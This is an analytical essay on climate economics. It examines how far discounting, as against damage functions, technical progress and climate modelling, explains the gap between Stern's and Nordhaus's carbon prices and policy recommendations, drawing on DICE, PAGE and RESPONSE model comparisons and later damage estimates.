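The close match between $360 and $350 is partly luck. In 2006, Nordhaus put the same ρ of 0.1% and η of 1 into DICE and got $159, about half the Review's figure. He wrote that he couldn't identify the reasons for the remaining gap because the models were different, and that results become extremely sensitive to other parameters when ρ is close to zero. The gap had closed by 2007 with Stern's two values unchanged, because Nordhaus had made other revisions to DICE and quoted a price for 2015 instead of 2005. The tenfold multiplier is much better evidence than the matching totals, because it was about nine in the earlier version and appeared again in PAGE.

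Two models can also reach similar totals for quite different reasons. *New insights from the PAGE09 model* (Hope, 2011) compared a later version of PAGE with the one behind the Review and found that the social cost of CO2 had risen only from $81 to $106 per tonne. But two larger changes had partly offset each other. Valuing damage from the standpoint of someone in the European Union, rather than the average person in the world, had multiplied the estimate by 4.3, while a higher range of discount rates had divided it by 2.7.

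Nordhaus also compared only a few results, one of which was the carbon price. In his 2006 run with Stern's values, the world's net saving rate almost doubled, and current consumption fell by about 14%, or $6 trillion a year. These changes don't occur in the Review, where saving is fixed outside the model and economic growth is an input. DICE reproduced Stern's carbon price, but in an economy that saves and invests far more than Stern's.

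Nordhaus changed ρ and η together in 2007, so those runs can't show how much of the tenfold difference comes from each. A run with ρ at 0.1% and η at 2 would have helped, but it still would not have given each parameter a fixed share. In Dietz and colleagues' results, the reductions from changing each parameter separately add up to 15.3 points, more than the whole 11% loss, because the two changes remove much of the same loss. The share an economist assigns to ρ therefore depends on which parameter they change first.

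A successful exchange doesn't rule out other explanations. Dietz and colleagues also replaced the ranges for PAGE's uncertain inputs with single best guesses, which is how Nordhaus usually ran DICE. With ρ and η left at Stern's values, this reduced the loss by 7.6 points, about as much as either change to the discount rate. Someone who had tried only this exchange might have concluded that the dispute was about risk.

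The test can't detect a mistake that both sides make. If DICE and PAGE both left out the same kind of harm, $35 and $360 would both be too low, and the three runs would still show a tenfold gap that follows the discount rate. The test also covers only values that someone in the dispute already holds. When Dietz and colleagues fixed the exponent in PAGE's damage function at 3, higher than either side's usual assumption, the estimated loss rose by 23.3 points, more than the changes to ρ and η together had lowered it.

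## How much of the gap the discount rate explains

Nordhaus's runs of DICE showed that Stern's discounting is enough to reproduce Stern's carbon price. But discounting might explain less of the disagreement about how fast to cut emissions and how much warming to accept, which governments also have to decide. The share of the gap that economists can assign to discounting as a whole depends on the order in which they change the model's assumptions, as does the share they can assign to ρ or η alone.

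### Both views in one model

In *Disentangling the Stern/Nordhaus Controversy*, Espagne, Perrissin Fabert and colleagues (2012) argued that the debate had focused too much on discounting. They put both men's views into RESPONSE, an integrated assessment model with the same basic structure as DICE and PAGE. They varied pure time preference, climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2) and how fast technical progress makes abatement cheaper.

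They gave Nordhaus a climate sensitivity of 3 °C and Stern 4 °C. In both views, a technology that could prevent all emissions costs $1,200 per tonne of CO2 in 2005. On Nordhaus's assumptions, its price falls by about 0.25% a year and reaches $950 in 2100. On Stern's, it falls by 5.22% a year, which would bring it to about $120 in 2050 and below $10 in 2100. Two values for each of three inputs make eight combinations, and four of them show most of what happens:

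| Run | Social cost of carbon per tonne of CO2, 2010 to 2130 | Share of emissions prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's view | $5 to $14.50 | 16% in 2010, 25.5% in 2130 |
| Nordhaus's view with Stern's discounting | $36 to $95 | about half in 2130 |
| Stern's view with Nordhaus's discounting | $7 to $20 | all by 2090 |
| Stern's view | $45 to $103 | all by about 2070 |

Stern's social cost of carbon for 2010 is nine times Nordhaus's. Using Stern's discount rate multiplies Nordhaus's figure by about 7, and using Nordhaus's divides Stern's by more than 6. For this output alone, the RESPONSE results support the usual view that the discount rate explains most of the gap.

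Technical progress explains far more of the gap in abatement than discounting does. With Stern's discounting, Nordhaus's view has nearly Stern's social cost of carbon, but in 2130 the world still emits about half of what it would without abatement, some 60 years after emissions end in Stern's view. With Nordhaus's discounting, emissions in Stern's view end only about 20 years later. Abatement never exceeds 55% by 2130 in the four combinations with slow technical progress, and it reaches 100% by 2100 in all four with fast progress.

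The reason is the cost curve in RESPONSE. With Nordhaus's settings, the cost of preventing one more tonne rises with the cube of the share of emissions already prevented, up to the full price of the replacement technology. Abatement is optimal when that cost equals the social cost of carbon, so the optimal share is the cube root of the social cost of carbon divided by the technology's price. With a social cost of carbon of $5 and a technology price of roughly $1,200, the optimal share is 16%. Multiplying the social cost of carbon by 7 multiplies abatement by only 1.9. But once the technology's price falls below the social cost of carbon, it is optimal to prevent all emissions. On Stern's assumptions the price falls to about $16 by 2090, so by then even the low social cost of carbon that comes with Nordhaus's discounting is high enough to justify preventing all emissions.

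The contrast between price and abatement is real but probably overstated. When Nordhaus put Stern's discounting into DICE, the optimal emissions cut was already 53% in 2015, a level that RESPONSE barely approaches by 2130. Part of the difference may come from a unit error in the price of the replacement technology. A price of $1,200 per tonne of carbon is about $327 per tonne of CO2, which is within the range Nordhaus used in the 2010 regional version of his model, so Espagne and colleagues probably mistook a price per tonne of carbon for one per tonne of CO2. At the lower price, a social cost of carbon of $95 would justify preventing nearly three-quarters of emissions in 2130. RESPONSE also stops in 2200, so it omits much of the distant damage that matters at a low discount rate. Correcting both problems would increase the effect of Stern's discounting, though the price of the replacement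 technology would still largely determine when emissions end.

### How good the imitations are

RESPONSE fixes η at 1, so Espagne and colleagues had to raise Nordhaus's ρ from 1.5% to 2.8% to give him a discount rate of 4.1% at 1.3% growth. Nordhaus accepts such substitutions as long as the interest rate stays the same, but "pure time preference" in their results therefore covers the whole difference in discounting, including the part that comes from η. Their version of Nordhaus also produces values only about half as large as those he recommended.

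The imitation of Stern also differs from the Review. Its 4 °C climate sensitivity comes from the Review's scenario with a highly sensitive climate, not its baseline. Espagne and colleagues didn't include Stern's higher damage estimates, which cover harms outside markets, among the assumptions they exchanged. They also assumed that even the first tonne of abatement cost $101 in 2005. As a result, emissions cuts begin in about 2020 in their version of Stern, although Stern wanted deep cuts immediately, and in 2010 in their version of Nordhaus.

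Because all eight runs use the same equations, comparing them still shows that an input can account for most of a gap in prices but little of a gap in policy. The comparisons are weaker evidence of how much each input contributed to the actual dispute.

### A strong effect and a large gap

Espagne and colleagues then expanded the test from three inputs to six by adding economic growth, the size of climate damage and the cost of the first units of abatement. They gave each input five values, which produced 5⁶, or 15,625, runs. For each of 13 dates from 2010 to 2130, they fitted one linear equation to predict the social cost of carbon from the inputs and another to predict abatement. They reported the results as elasticities, so −0.7 means that raising an input by 1% lowers the output by about 0.7%.

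Espagne and colleagues concluded that time preference matters but does not dominate. The elasticity of the social cost of carbon is about 1 with respect to climate sensitivity, −0.7 with respect to time preference and only −0.07 with respect to technical progress. These values change little over time, while the elasticity with respect to growth rises to 1.4 by 2130. For abatement, the effect of time preference peaks around 2040, and from 2050 climate sensitivity and technical progress both have larger effects than time preference.

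These elasticities alone don't show how much each input contributes to the gap between Stern and Nordhaus. That also depends on how far apart their values for the input are. In RESPONSE, the two men's climate sensitivities differ by a third, while their values of ρ differ by a factor of 28. If the five values of each input are evenly spaced, the fitted equation implies that raising climate sensitivity from 3 °C to 4 °C raises the social cost of carbon by about a quarter of its average across the runs. On the same assumption, lowering ρ from 2.8% to 0.1% raises it by about 1.3 times that average, or five times as much.

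The linear equations explain between 54% and 90% of the variation, depending on the date and the output. For the social cost of carbon, the share falls from about 70% to 56% by 2130. RESPONSE always gives the same output for the same inputs, so all of the remaining variation comes from nonlinear effects, including cases where one input changes the effect of another.

### From 3.5 °C to 1.7 °C

*Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (Hänsel, Drupp and Johansson, 2020) examines a different gap, between Nordhaus's optimal policy in the 2016 version of DICE, which allows 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, and governments' commitment in the Paris Agreement to keep warming well below 2 °C. Hänsel and colleagues changed DICE one step at a time and recalculated the optimal policy after each change, which makes their results unusually useful for studying the order of changes.

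Hänsel and colleagues began with the climate module of DICE, Nordhaus's model. The more carbon people have already emitted, the larger the share of each new tonne that stays in the air. Nordhaus had apparently fitted his carbon cycle to a release of 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, about five times the total compatible with the Paris targets, so DICE kept too much carbon in the air on low-emission paths. Its surface temperature also responded too slowly at first, and its deep ocean too quickly later. Hänsel and colleagues corrected both problems and left the climate sensitivity at 3.1 °C, and optimal warming fell to just under 3 °C.

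Next they adopted a damage function from a newer survey of the literature, in which 3 °C of warming costs 6.7% of world output instead of 2.1%. That lowered optimal warming to 2.2 °C.

Finally, they replaced Nordhaus's discounting, by then a ρ of 1.5% and an η of 1.45, with the views of 173 experts who had answered a survey. They summarized these views in two ways. One was to run DICE with each expert's own ρ and η and take the median outcome at each date, which gave 2.0 °C. The other was to run DICE once with the median ρ (0.5%) and the median η (1), which gave 1.7 °C. The table also includes the effect of discounting at the earlier stages:

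| Optimal warming in 2100 | Nordhaus's ρ and η | Median outcome | Median ρ and η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DICE | 3.5 °C | 3.1 °C | 2.5 °C |
| With the climate module corrected | 3.0 °C | 2.6 °C | 2.1 °C |
| With higher damages as well | 2.2 °C | 2.0 °C | 1.7 °C |
| With all further changes | 2.0 °C | 1.8 °C | 1.4 °C |

The further changes were a lower path for greenhouse gases other than CO2, an earlier date (2050 instead of 2160) from which the world can remove more CO2 than it emits, and a limit on how fast emissions can fall. Almost all of the additional cooling comes from the lower path for other gases. That change is harder to accept as a correction, because the path comes from a scenario that already meets a strict climate target, and DICE includes no cost for achieving it.

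Even so, the first column shows that the optimum can be about 2 °C with Nordhaus's discounting unchanged. In a shorter account of the work, Hänsel and colleagues described their changes to the climate part of the model as corrections and the discount rate as an ethical choice. They also reported that Nordhaus agreed their damage function would lower his optimal warming by about 1 °C, though this doesn't mean he agreed that the function is right.

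Whether the climate correction narrows the gap between Nordhaus and people who want stricter policy also depends on which output is compared. The correction lowers optimal warming by half a degree, which moves his result towards the Paris targets. But it widens the gap in carbon prices, because it lowers his social cost of carbon for 2020 from $37 to $31 per tonne of CO2. Each tonne does less harm when less of it stays in the air.

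### Why the order matters

Correcting the climate module in the original DICE, raising its damages and using the median ρ and η lowers optimal warming by 1.8 °C, from 3.5 °C to 1.7 °C. If discounting changes first, it lowers warming from 3.5 °C to 2.5 °C, which is 1.0 °C or 56% of the total. (Hänsel and colleagues gave this reduction as 1.1 °C in their accepted manuscript; the corrected article has 1.0 °C.) If discounting changes last, it lowers warming from 2.2 °C to 1.7 °C, which is 0.5 °C or 28% of the total. Both orders start and end at the same points, so neither percentage is more accurate.

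Changing the discount rate has less effect once the climate module and damage function have been updated, because there is less warming left to prevent. With both updates, optimal warming doesn't fall below about 1.6 °C, even with the discounting views of the experts who gave the future the most weight. It can't go lower because past emissions have already caused some warming and DICE, at that stage, doesn't allow net removal of CO2 until 2160. The higher damage function brings the optimum close to 1.6 °C even with Nordhaus's discounting.

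The social cost of carbon has no such limit. Hänsel and colleagues reported enough runs to compare the two outputs directly, starting from DICE with its climate module corrected and using the median ρ and η:

| What changes | Optimal warming in 2100 | Social cost of carbon in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither discounting nor damages | 3.0 °C | $31 |
| Discounting only | 2.1 °C | $130 |
| Damages only | 2.2 °C | $90 |
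| Both | 1.7 °C | $317 |

Changing the discount rate adds $99 to the social cost of carbon if done before changing the damage function and $227 if done after, the opposite of the pattern for warming. The social cost of carbon is roughly future damage multiplied by the weight people put on the future, so extra weight adds more dollars when the damage is larger.

Changing the discounting multiplies the social cost of carbon by 4.2 if it is done first and by 3.5 if it is done last, so the effect measured as a ratio hardly depends on the order. This helps explain why the original diagnosis looked so clear, because economists compared Stern's and Nordhaus's carbon prices as a ratio, ten to one.

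### Averaging over every order

In 1953, the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a coalition's joint gains among its members. Applied to a model, his method involves changing the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging, for each input, how much the output moves when that input changes. These averages, called Shapley values, always add up to the whole gap.

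The only two changes are to discounting and damages, so they can be made in two orders. Changing discounting lowers optimal warming by 0.9 °C if done first and 0.5 °C if done second, an average of 0.7 °C. Changing damages lowers it by 0.8 °C and 0.4 °C respectively, an average of 0.6 °C. The two averages add up to the full 1.3 °C gap. For the social cost of carbon, the same calculation attributes $163 of the $286 gap to discounting and $123 to damages.

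With the climate correction as a third input, the changes can be made in six orders, and averaging over them requires eight different runs. Hänsel and colleagues reported six of these, and Nordhaus's estimate that the damage function alone would lower his optimum by about 1 °C roughly supplies a seventh. The missing run combines new discounting with higher damages in the uncorrected climate module. If no change raises optimal warming, discounting's average contribution must be between about 0.65 °C and 0.8 °C, or 36% to 44% of the 1.8 °C gap. Anyone can calculate the exact figure by running the model's code, which Hänsel (2021) made public in *Data and code for "Climate economics support for the UN climate targets"*.

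The Shapley value is a fair way to divide a gap if someone needs a single number for each input. But a Shapley value of 0.7 °C could come from an input that always contributes 0.7 °C, or from one that contributes 1.4 °C in one order and nothing in the other. In the second case, the input could be decisive or irrelevant, depending on what people have already agreed on.

The result also depends on which summary of the 173 experts' views is used as the endpoint of the gap. If the median outcome replaces the median ρ and η, the average effect of discounting falls to 0.3 °C and that of the damage function rises to 0.7 °C. Hänsel and colleagues wrote that, of all their changes, discounting had the largest effect on optimal warming. That is true for the median ρ and η, but for the median outcome the damage function has more than twice the effect of discounting.

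The share credited to discounting also depends on how people group the inputs. Suppose a gap closes only after ρ, η and the damage function have all changed. Discounting is credited with half of the gap if ρ and η count as one input, and two-thirds if they count as two. Economists who write about "the discount rate" and those who write about its parameters could therefore calculate different shares from the same model runs.

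The least convincing feature of the average is that it gives every order equal weight. If the carbon cycle in DICE was wrong, both sides should correct it before they argue about ethics, and there is then no reason to include the effect of discounting in the uncorrected model. Someone deciding whether to change their mind about policy usually wants to know what one change would do, given everything else they believe, and an average over all orders doesn't measure that.

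### What "largely the discount rate" can mean

The claim that the discount rate explains most of the gap holds up well for the social cost of carbon in 2006 and 2007. Swapping Stern's and Nordhaus's discounting assumptions accounts for most of the ratio between their figures in DICE, PAGE and RESPONSE, and in RESPONSE this is true whichever way the swap is made. The claim doesn't hold for the date when emissions should end. In RESPONSE, averaging over every order in which the assumptions could be changed would attribute about four-fifths of the gap in 2130 abatement to technical progress. Anyone making the claim therefore has to specify the output, and anyone giving a percentage also has to specify what else changed and in what order.

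A parameter exchange also can't show that discounting is the most important input for climate policy, because it misses errors that both sides share. According to Espagne and colleagues, the standard damage estimates in DICE and PAGE were similar, at 1 to 5% of output for 4 °C of warming. Exchanging them would have changed little and made the damage function look unimportant. Yet when Hänsel and colleagues raised the damages in DICE, optimal warming fell by about as much as when they replaced Nordhaus's discounting with the median ρ and η.

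With the climate module corrected, 23% of the 173 experts' choices of ρ and η led to optimal warming below 2 °C in 2100. That share rose to 48% with the higher damage function and to 76% after the further changes. The experts' discounting, and so their disagreement about it, was the same at every stage. But the higher damage function alone brought optimal warming below 2 °C for about a quarter of them. If they cared about that threshold, the damage function was a crux for them, even though it had explained so little of the original gap between Stern and Nordhaus.

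## The dispute over the damage function

Stern and Nordhaus disagreed far less about how much harm warming would do than about how to discount it. Later critics thought both men had badly underestimated the harm, at least at high temperatures. If the critics are right, both carbon prices were too low in 2007, and the two sides could have agreed on a discount rate and still had the wrong price.

### Two curves that agree up to 3 °C

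In the 2023 version of DICE, Nordhaus and his co-author Lint Barrage set the linear term of the damage function to zero. In the working-paper version of *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, that leaves

D = 0.003467 T²

where D is the share of output lost and T is the warming since 1765. At 3 °C the loss is 0.003467 × 9, or 3.12% of output. At 6 °C it is 0.003467 × 36, or 12.5%. Even 12 °C would cost only half of output, so a world that had grown ten times richer in the meantime would still be five times as rich as today.

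This version subtracts the loss from output directly. Older versions divided output by 1 + D, and Weitzman once suggested multiplying it by exp(−βT²). The choice among these forms makes little difference at the temperatures economists usually discuss. Set all three to lose 3.12% at 3 °C, and at 6 °C they lose 12.5%, 11.4% and 11.9%. The power of T matters far more. In 2012 Weitzman proposed a function that keeps a squared term much like Nordhaus's and adds a second term with a higher power:

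share of output left = 1 / [1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754]

At 3 °C the new term adds less than 0.01 to the denominator. At 6 °C it adds 0.91.

| Warming | Loss in DICE (2023) | Loss with Weitzman's function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 3 °C | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 4 °C | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| 5 °C | 8.7% | 25% |
| 6 °C | 12.5% | 50% |

The world has warmed by less than 2 °C so far, and over that range Weitzman's curve is slightly lower than the one in DICE. Economists cannot tell from observations which curve is right. Weitzman chose the second term so that 6 °C of warming would halve output, and he had no more data for that temperature than Nordhaus did. Modellers fit these curves to estimates for roughly 1 to 4 °C, so the loss they project at 6 °C depends on the exponent they happened to choose.

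### Why the exchange missed it

The standard damage estimates in DICE and PAGE were similar, so a parameter exchange couldn't reveal an error that both shared. If the true damage were five times as high, both carbon prices would rise about fivefold and the tenfold gap would remain.

The estimates weren't fully independent. Baer (2007), in *The worth of an ice-sheet*, traced the Review's allowance for catastrophes to a survey of experts that Nordhaus had published in 1994. In a plot of 1,000 runs of PAGE, catastrophic losses are effectively zero up to about 3 °C and never exceed about 3% of GDP until warming reaches almost 4.5 °C. Yet a chart in the Review's own summary shows the risk of irreversible melting of the Greenland ice sheet beginning at about 1.5 °C and becoming severe by 3 °C. Complete melting could raise the sea by six or seven metres, though it might take many hundreds of years.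 Baer concluded that the model must assign this risk a tiny probability or a tiny value, and that nobody could tell which, because PAGE combines all catastrophes in a single number.

### Pindyck's objection and the modellers' replies

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known attack on these curves. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he argued that no economic theory implies a squared term, or any other form, and that there are no data for estimating the coefficients at high temperatures. Economists have studied how weather affects harvests and deaths, but only over short periods and for small changes in temperature, so they have no observations of an economy 20 or 50 years after 5 °C of warming.

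He also found the usual justification circular. Nordhaus had supported his curve by citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, which put the loss at 1 to 5% of GDP for 4 °C of warming. The IPCC had taken that range from its own survey of integrated assessment models.

Modellers often respond to this kind of doubt by giving the coefficients a probability distribution and running the model many times. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, replied that this does not change the form of the equation. A cubic curve that matches DICE at 3 °C gives a loss of 25% at 6 °C, twice what DICE gives. Varying the coefficient of a squared term won't show that the term should have been cubed.

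Nordhaus considered even rough damage estimates "indispensable for making sensible decisions". A government that sets a carbon price has to weigh the cost of abatement against the damage it would prevent. The most persuasive defence of modelling that Pindyck lists is that experts without a formal model still rely on one in their heads, and that it's better to write it down. He answers that a computer model makes guesses look like science, and that economists should ask experts directly how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. In his example, there is a 20% chance of losing 10% of GDP, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing 50%. The expected loss is 7.5% of GDP, which is itself a rough damage estimate. The modellers are therefore right that some estimate is unavoidable, but Pindyck's approach makes it much more obvious that the numbers are guesses.

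Barrage and Nordhaus offer a more specific defence in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*. They put a "warning label" on the equation for large temperature increases and point out that their scenarios stay between 1 and 4 °C for the first hundred years. This defence is reasonable at Nordhaus's discount rate, which gives very little weight to harm after the first century. It works poorly at Stern's low rate, because most of the weight then falls on later centuries, when unchecked warming will probably have passed 4 °C. A lower discount rate therefore makes the result depend more on the high-temperature part of the damage function, for which there is almost no evidence.

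### What surveys of the estimates show

Without a theory, economists can at least combine existing estimates in a meta-analysis, which fits one curve to the results of many studies. Early meta-analyses of climate damage treated every published estimate as independent evidence, although some were duplicates and others built on earlier ones. This made the curve look more certain than it was and gave too much weight to established authors.

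Howard and Sterner (2017), in *Few and Not So Far Between*, tested for duplicates and several other sources of bias, such as omitted variables and too much reliance on published work. Their preferred estimate is a 6.7% loss at 3 °C. Hänsel and colleagues put this figure into DICE in place of 2.1% because the meta-analysis behind the lower figure had counted some evidence more than once. If damage rises with the square of temperature, a 6.7% loss at 3 °C becomes about 27% at 6 °C.

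Barrage and Nordhaus have since raised the DICE figure to 3.12%. A new survey of the literature accounts for 1.62 percentage points, up from 1.22 in the previous version. Another percentage point comes from a study of tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes and can't easily change back. The last half point is the modellers' own adjustment for what the studies generally omit, including biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. Nearly half of the total now comes from outside the survey, so the criticism that modellers choose these numbers has some merit even for the most carefully documented version of DICE.

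The optimal policy in the new version allows 2.6 °C of warming by 2100, compared with 3.5 °C in the 2016 version. Higher damages account for only part of the change, because Barrage and Nordhaus also revised the climate module and discount rate, and let policy reduce greenhouse gases other than CO2.

*Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* also runs the model with a damage function based on Howard and Sterner's work. It sets damage at 9% for 3 °C of warming, a middle value among the results Howard and Sterner prefer and higher than the 6.7% that Hänsel and colleagues used. This raises the social cost of a tonne of CO2 in 2020 from $50 to $124 on the optimal path, and a 2 °C limit then passes the cost-benefit test. The discount rate still changes the figure more, and lowering a constant rate from 5% to 1% raises it from $32 to $485.

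Economists haven't agreed on which meta-analysis to trust. *Between Two Worlds* (2022) notes that Nordhaus used two completely different damage functions, both from meta-analyses, in the paper that accompanied his Nobel prize. In slides for a workshop in Gothenburg, Howard (2026) reported that the disparities remained after recent updates, and that the US Environmental Protection Agency had used his and Sterner's estimates for its 2023 figures. Pooling studies requires judgment about which studies to include and how to treat those that depend on one another.

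However, several recent models give similar results at similar discount rates. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* uses GIVE, an open-source model with updated damage functions, and reports $185 per tonne at a near-term rate of 2%. DICE gives $176 at a constant 2%. Barrage and Nordhaus take this agreement as support for their estimate. It is some support, but DICE and PAGE also gave similar results in 2007, when both may have had the same omissions.

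### Damage to output or to its growth

In DICE, warming reduces each year's output by a percentage but does not affect the pace of technical progress. If the loss is 1% every year for a century, output at the end of the century is about 1% lower than it would have been, or slightly lower still because people have had less to invest. If warming instead reduces yearly growth from 2% to 1.9%, output is about 9% lower after a century and about 18% lower after two.

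Pindyck thought damage to growth was more plausible because some harm, such as the destruction of ecosystems, is permanent, and because money spent on sea walls and air conditioning isn't available for research or new factories. He also cited a study by Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who followed 136 countries over 50 years and found that higher temperatures reduced GDP growth.

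Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel extended this work in 2015. They compared each country's hot years with its own cooler ones to remove the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as their institutions. They projected that unchecked warming would leave average world income about 23% lower in 2100 than it would otherwise be. Modellers have since converted these growth losses into damage functions. *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty* uses one as its high case, with Howard and Sterner's estimate as the medium case and the 2016 version of DICE as the low one. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* puts the Burke damages into the 2013 version of DICE and finds that the agreement's benefits outweigh its costs.

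Studies of hot years, however, can support two different equations for the effect of a hotter climate. In the first, the temperature itself affects growth, so a country that becomes a degree hotter grows more slowly forever, even after the climate has settled. In the second, only a change in temperature affects growth, so when warming stops, the country returns to its old growth rate from a lower level of output. Tol (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change*, found the first equation inconsistent with studies of climate and the second consistent in principle. This is a good reason to distrust projections in which a small effect on growth continues for centuries, but the second equation still allows large permanent losses. To tell the two equations apart, economists would need to observe output for many years after a lasting change in temperature. Much of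 the range in the meta-analyses comes from the same uncertainty. In an update of Howard and Sterner's data, the estimated loss at 3 °C, excluding catastrophes, ranges from 3.2% to 9.2% depending on the treatment of growth.

In a 2015 paper, Stern and Simon Dietz, who had run PAGE for the Review, modified DICE so that warming could slow growth by harming capital and productivity as well as current output. They also tried steeper damage functions like Weitzman's and treated climate sensitivity as uncertain, but kept Nordhaus's rate of pure time preference. The optimal policy changed from modest emissions cuts that tighten slowly to deep cuts, so Stern could reach roughly his earlier conclusion without using his own rate.

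Damage to growth accumulates, so it can cause large losses even if the damage estimate for a given temperature stays the same. Suppose that a twentieth of DICE's 3.12% loss at 3 °C fell on productivity, which would then shrink by about 0.16% a year relative to its normal path. After 50 years at that temperature, productivity would be 7.5% lower, and after a century more than 14% lower.

Dietz and Stern changed the structure of DICE, so nobody could have reproduced their result just by adjusting ψ₂. But once someone has written a new equation, other people can use it as easily as a new parameter. Climate Interactive's *En‑ROADS June 2023* (2023) describes a public climate simulator that lets users choose the Dietz and Stern damage function from several alternatives. If such a menu had existed in 2007, someone might have found out much sooner how much the policy depended on the damage function.

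### Larger estimates and a retraction

Pindyck saw a rough consensus that damages would be small at 2 or 3 °C of warming, though he thought it might be completely wrong. That consensus no longer exists. In the latest version of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2024) estimate that 1 °C of warming reduces world GDP by over 20% in the long run. They say earlier estimates implied a loss of 1 to 3% per degree.

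Bilal and Känzig got such a large figure because they used natural variation in the average temperature of the whole world, which is much more closely related to extreme events than national temperatures are. Earlier studies compared temperatures in individual countries, which tends to miss any harm that reaches all countries at once. But the world has only one temperature record, so there are few independent observations, and a recession that happened to follow a hot year could look like climate damage. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, considers the method useful for testing whether studies of local temperature miss shocks shared across countries, but notes that it loses information about differences between places.

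Bilal and Känzig put the social cost of carbon at more than $1,200 per tonne, about 18 times the $66 in the baseline run of DICE. Part of the difference may come from discounting, but DICE gives only $176 even at a constant 2% discount rate. Disagreement about damage may now separate published carbon prices almost as much as disagreement about discounting separated Stern's from Nordhaus's. The new estimates are still unsettled. An earlier version of their paper, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, gave a loss of 12% per degree and a carbon price of $1,367, so the damage estimate rose by at least two-thirds between versions without a matching rise in the price. The paper appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026.

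In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published another large estimate in *Nature*, which the journal later retracted. They used data for regions within countries and tried to avoid choosing between permanent and temporary effects on growth by estimating how long each effect lasted. They projected a 19% loss of income by the middle of the century, or $38 trillion a year by 2049.

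Two critiques followed in August 2025. As Retraction Watch (2025) reported, the first showed that the study implied a 62% loss of world GDP by 2100, about three times the loss estimated in similar studies, and that removing Uzbekistan brought the estimate into line with them. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the Uzbek figures for 1995 to 1999 had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices, which produced a huge jump in 2000, when the data source changed. In the second, Christof Schötz argued that the study understated its uncertainty because it treated regions whose economies move together as separate evidence. Howard and Sterner had found much the same fault in the early meta-analyses.

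Kotz and his colleagues corrected the data and changed their method. The central estimate fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. The changes were too large for a published correction, and PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) announced on 3 December that the team had withdrawn the paper and would submit a new version. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignored many strong correlations between distant but economically connected regions.

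By then central banks were using the figures, as Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) reported. According to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*, a network of central banks and financial supervisors had only just used them to update its climate scenarios. The retraction removes one high estimate but is not evidence for a low one. It also gives some support to Pindyck's worry about false precision, because an error in five years of one country's data disproportionately affected a global projection.

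### Whose crux it was

When two people agree about a claim on which both their conclusions depend, it can be a crux for each of them, yet neither has much reason to examine it.

The damage function seems to be a crux for Nordhaus. When his model combines his own approach to discounting with a damage function based on Howard and Sterner's work, it supports a 2 °C limit. He and Barrage published that run but kept the lower damage function for their main results. His case for allowing more than 2 °C therefore depends partly on which reading of the damage literature is right, and new evidence on damages could change that case even if his views on ethics and markets stayed the same.

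Stern's case for acting early would have held even if damages were much lower than he estimated. The Review's central estimate of the loss was roughly 11 times the cost of avoiding most of it, so damages would have had to be about a tenth of what he thought to change the conclusion. The decision about how far to cut emissions was more sensitive to the damage estimate. Baer pointed out that the Review judged targets below 450 parts per million not worth their cost, although 450 gave at best an even chance of staying below 2 °C and left a roughly 20% chance of exceeding 3 °C. Placing a higher value on the ice sheets could have reversed that judgement.

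Baer also thought that data could not settle what an ice sheet is worth, because people have to decide how much they care about losing it. If he is right, the damage function contains normative parameters too, and better measurement would settle only part of the dispute over it. But the rest of the function is empirical, which made it a more promising subject for Stern to raise with Nordhaus than ρ. Nordhaus could accept that warming slows growth and still choose his discount rate from market returns.

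## Objections to the structure of the models

Anyone who thinks Nordhaus's ρ is too high can lower it in DICE and recalculate the carbon price. But DICE has only one good, so a modeller would have to write a new equation to represent the view that no quantity of phones and cars makes up for a lost coral reef. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai 2025) also distinguishes uncertain parameters from uncertain structure. Its example of uncertain structure is the change in DICE's climate equations between the 2016 and 2023 versions.

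Soon after the Stern Review, economists raised objections to the models' structure that could support strict policy without Stern's discount rate.

### Goods that growth can't replace

DICE treats harm from warming as a loss of output like any other, so people who are seven times as rich can easily make up for it. Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, objected that people will be richer in some things and not in others. The supply of phones can keep growing while clean water and wild species stay the same or decline, which will make what remains of them more valuable. This effect can be strong for food. Sterner and Persson put agriculture at 24% of world output, a figure from the Stern Review that is several times too high, but their argument holds for any share. At 24%, losing 1% of farm output might cost 0.24% of GDP, but losing half would cost far more than 12%, because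 people would bid up the price of the remaining food.

Sterner and Persson replaced consumption in DICE's welfare equation with a mixture of two goods:

[(1 − γ)C^(1−1/σ) + γE^(1−1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here C is ordinary consumption and E is environmental goods, which decline as the world warms. They set γ at 0.1, so that people today get about 10% of their welfare from the environment. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one good can replace the other, and they set it at 0.5.

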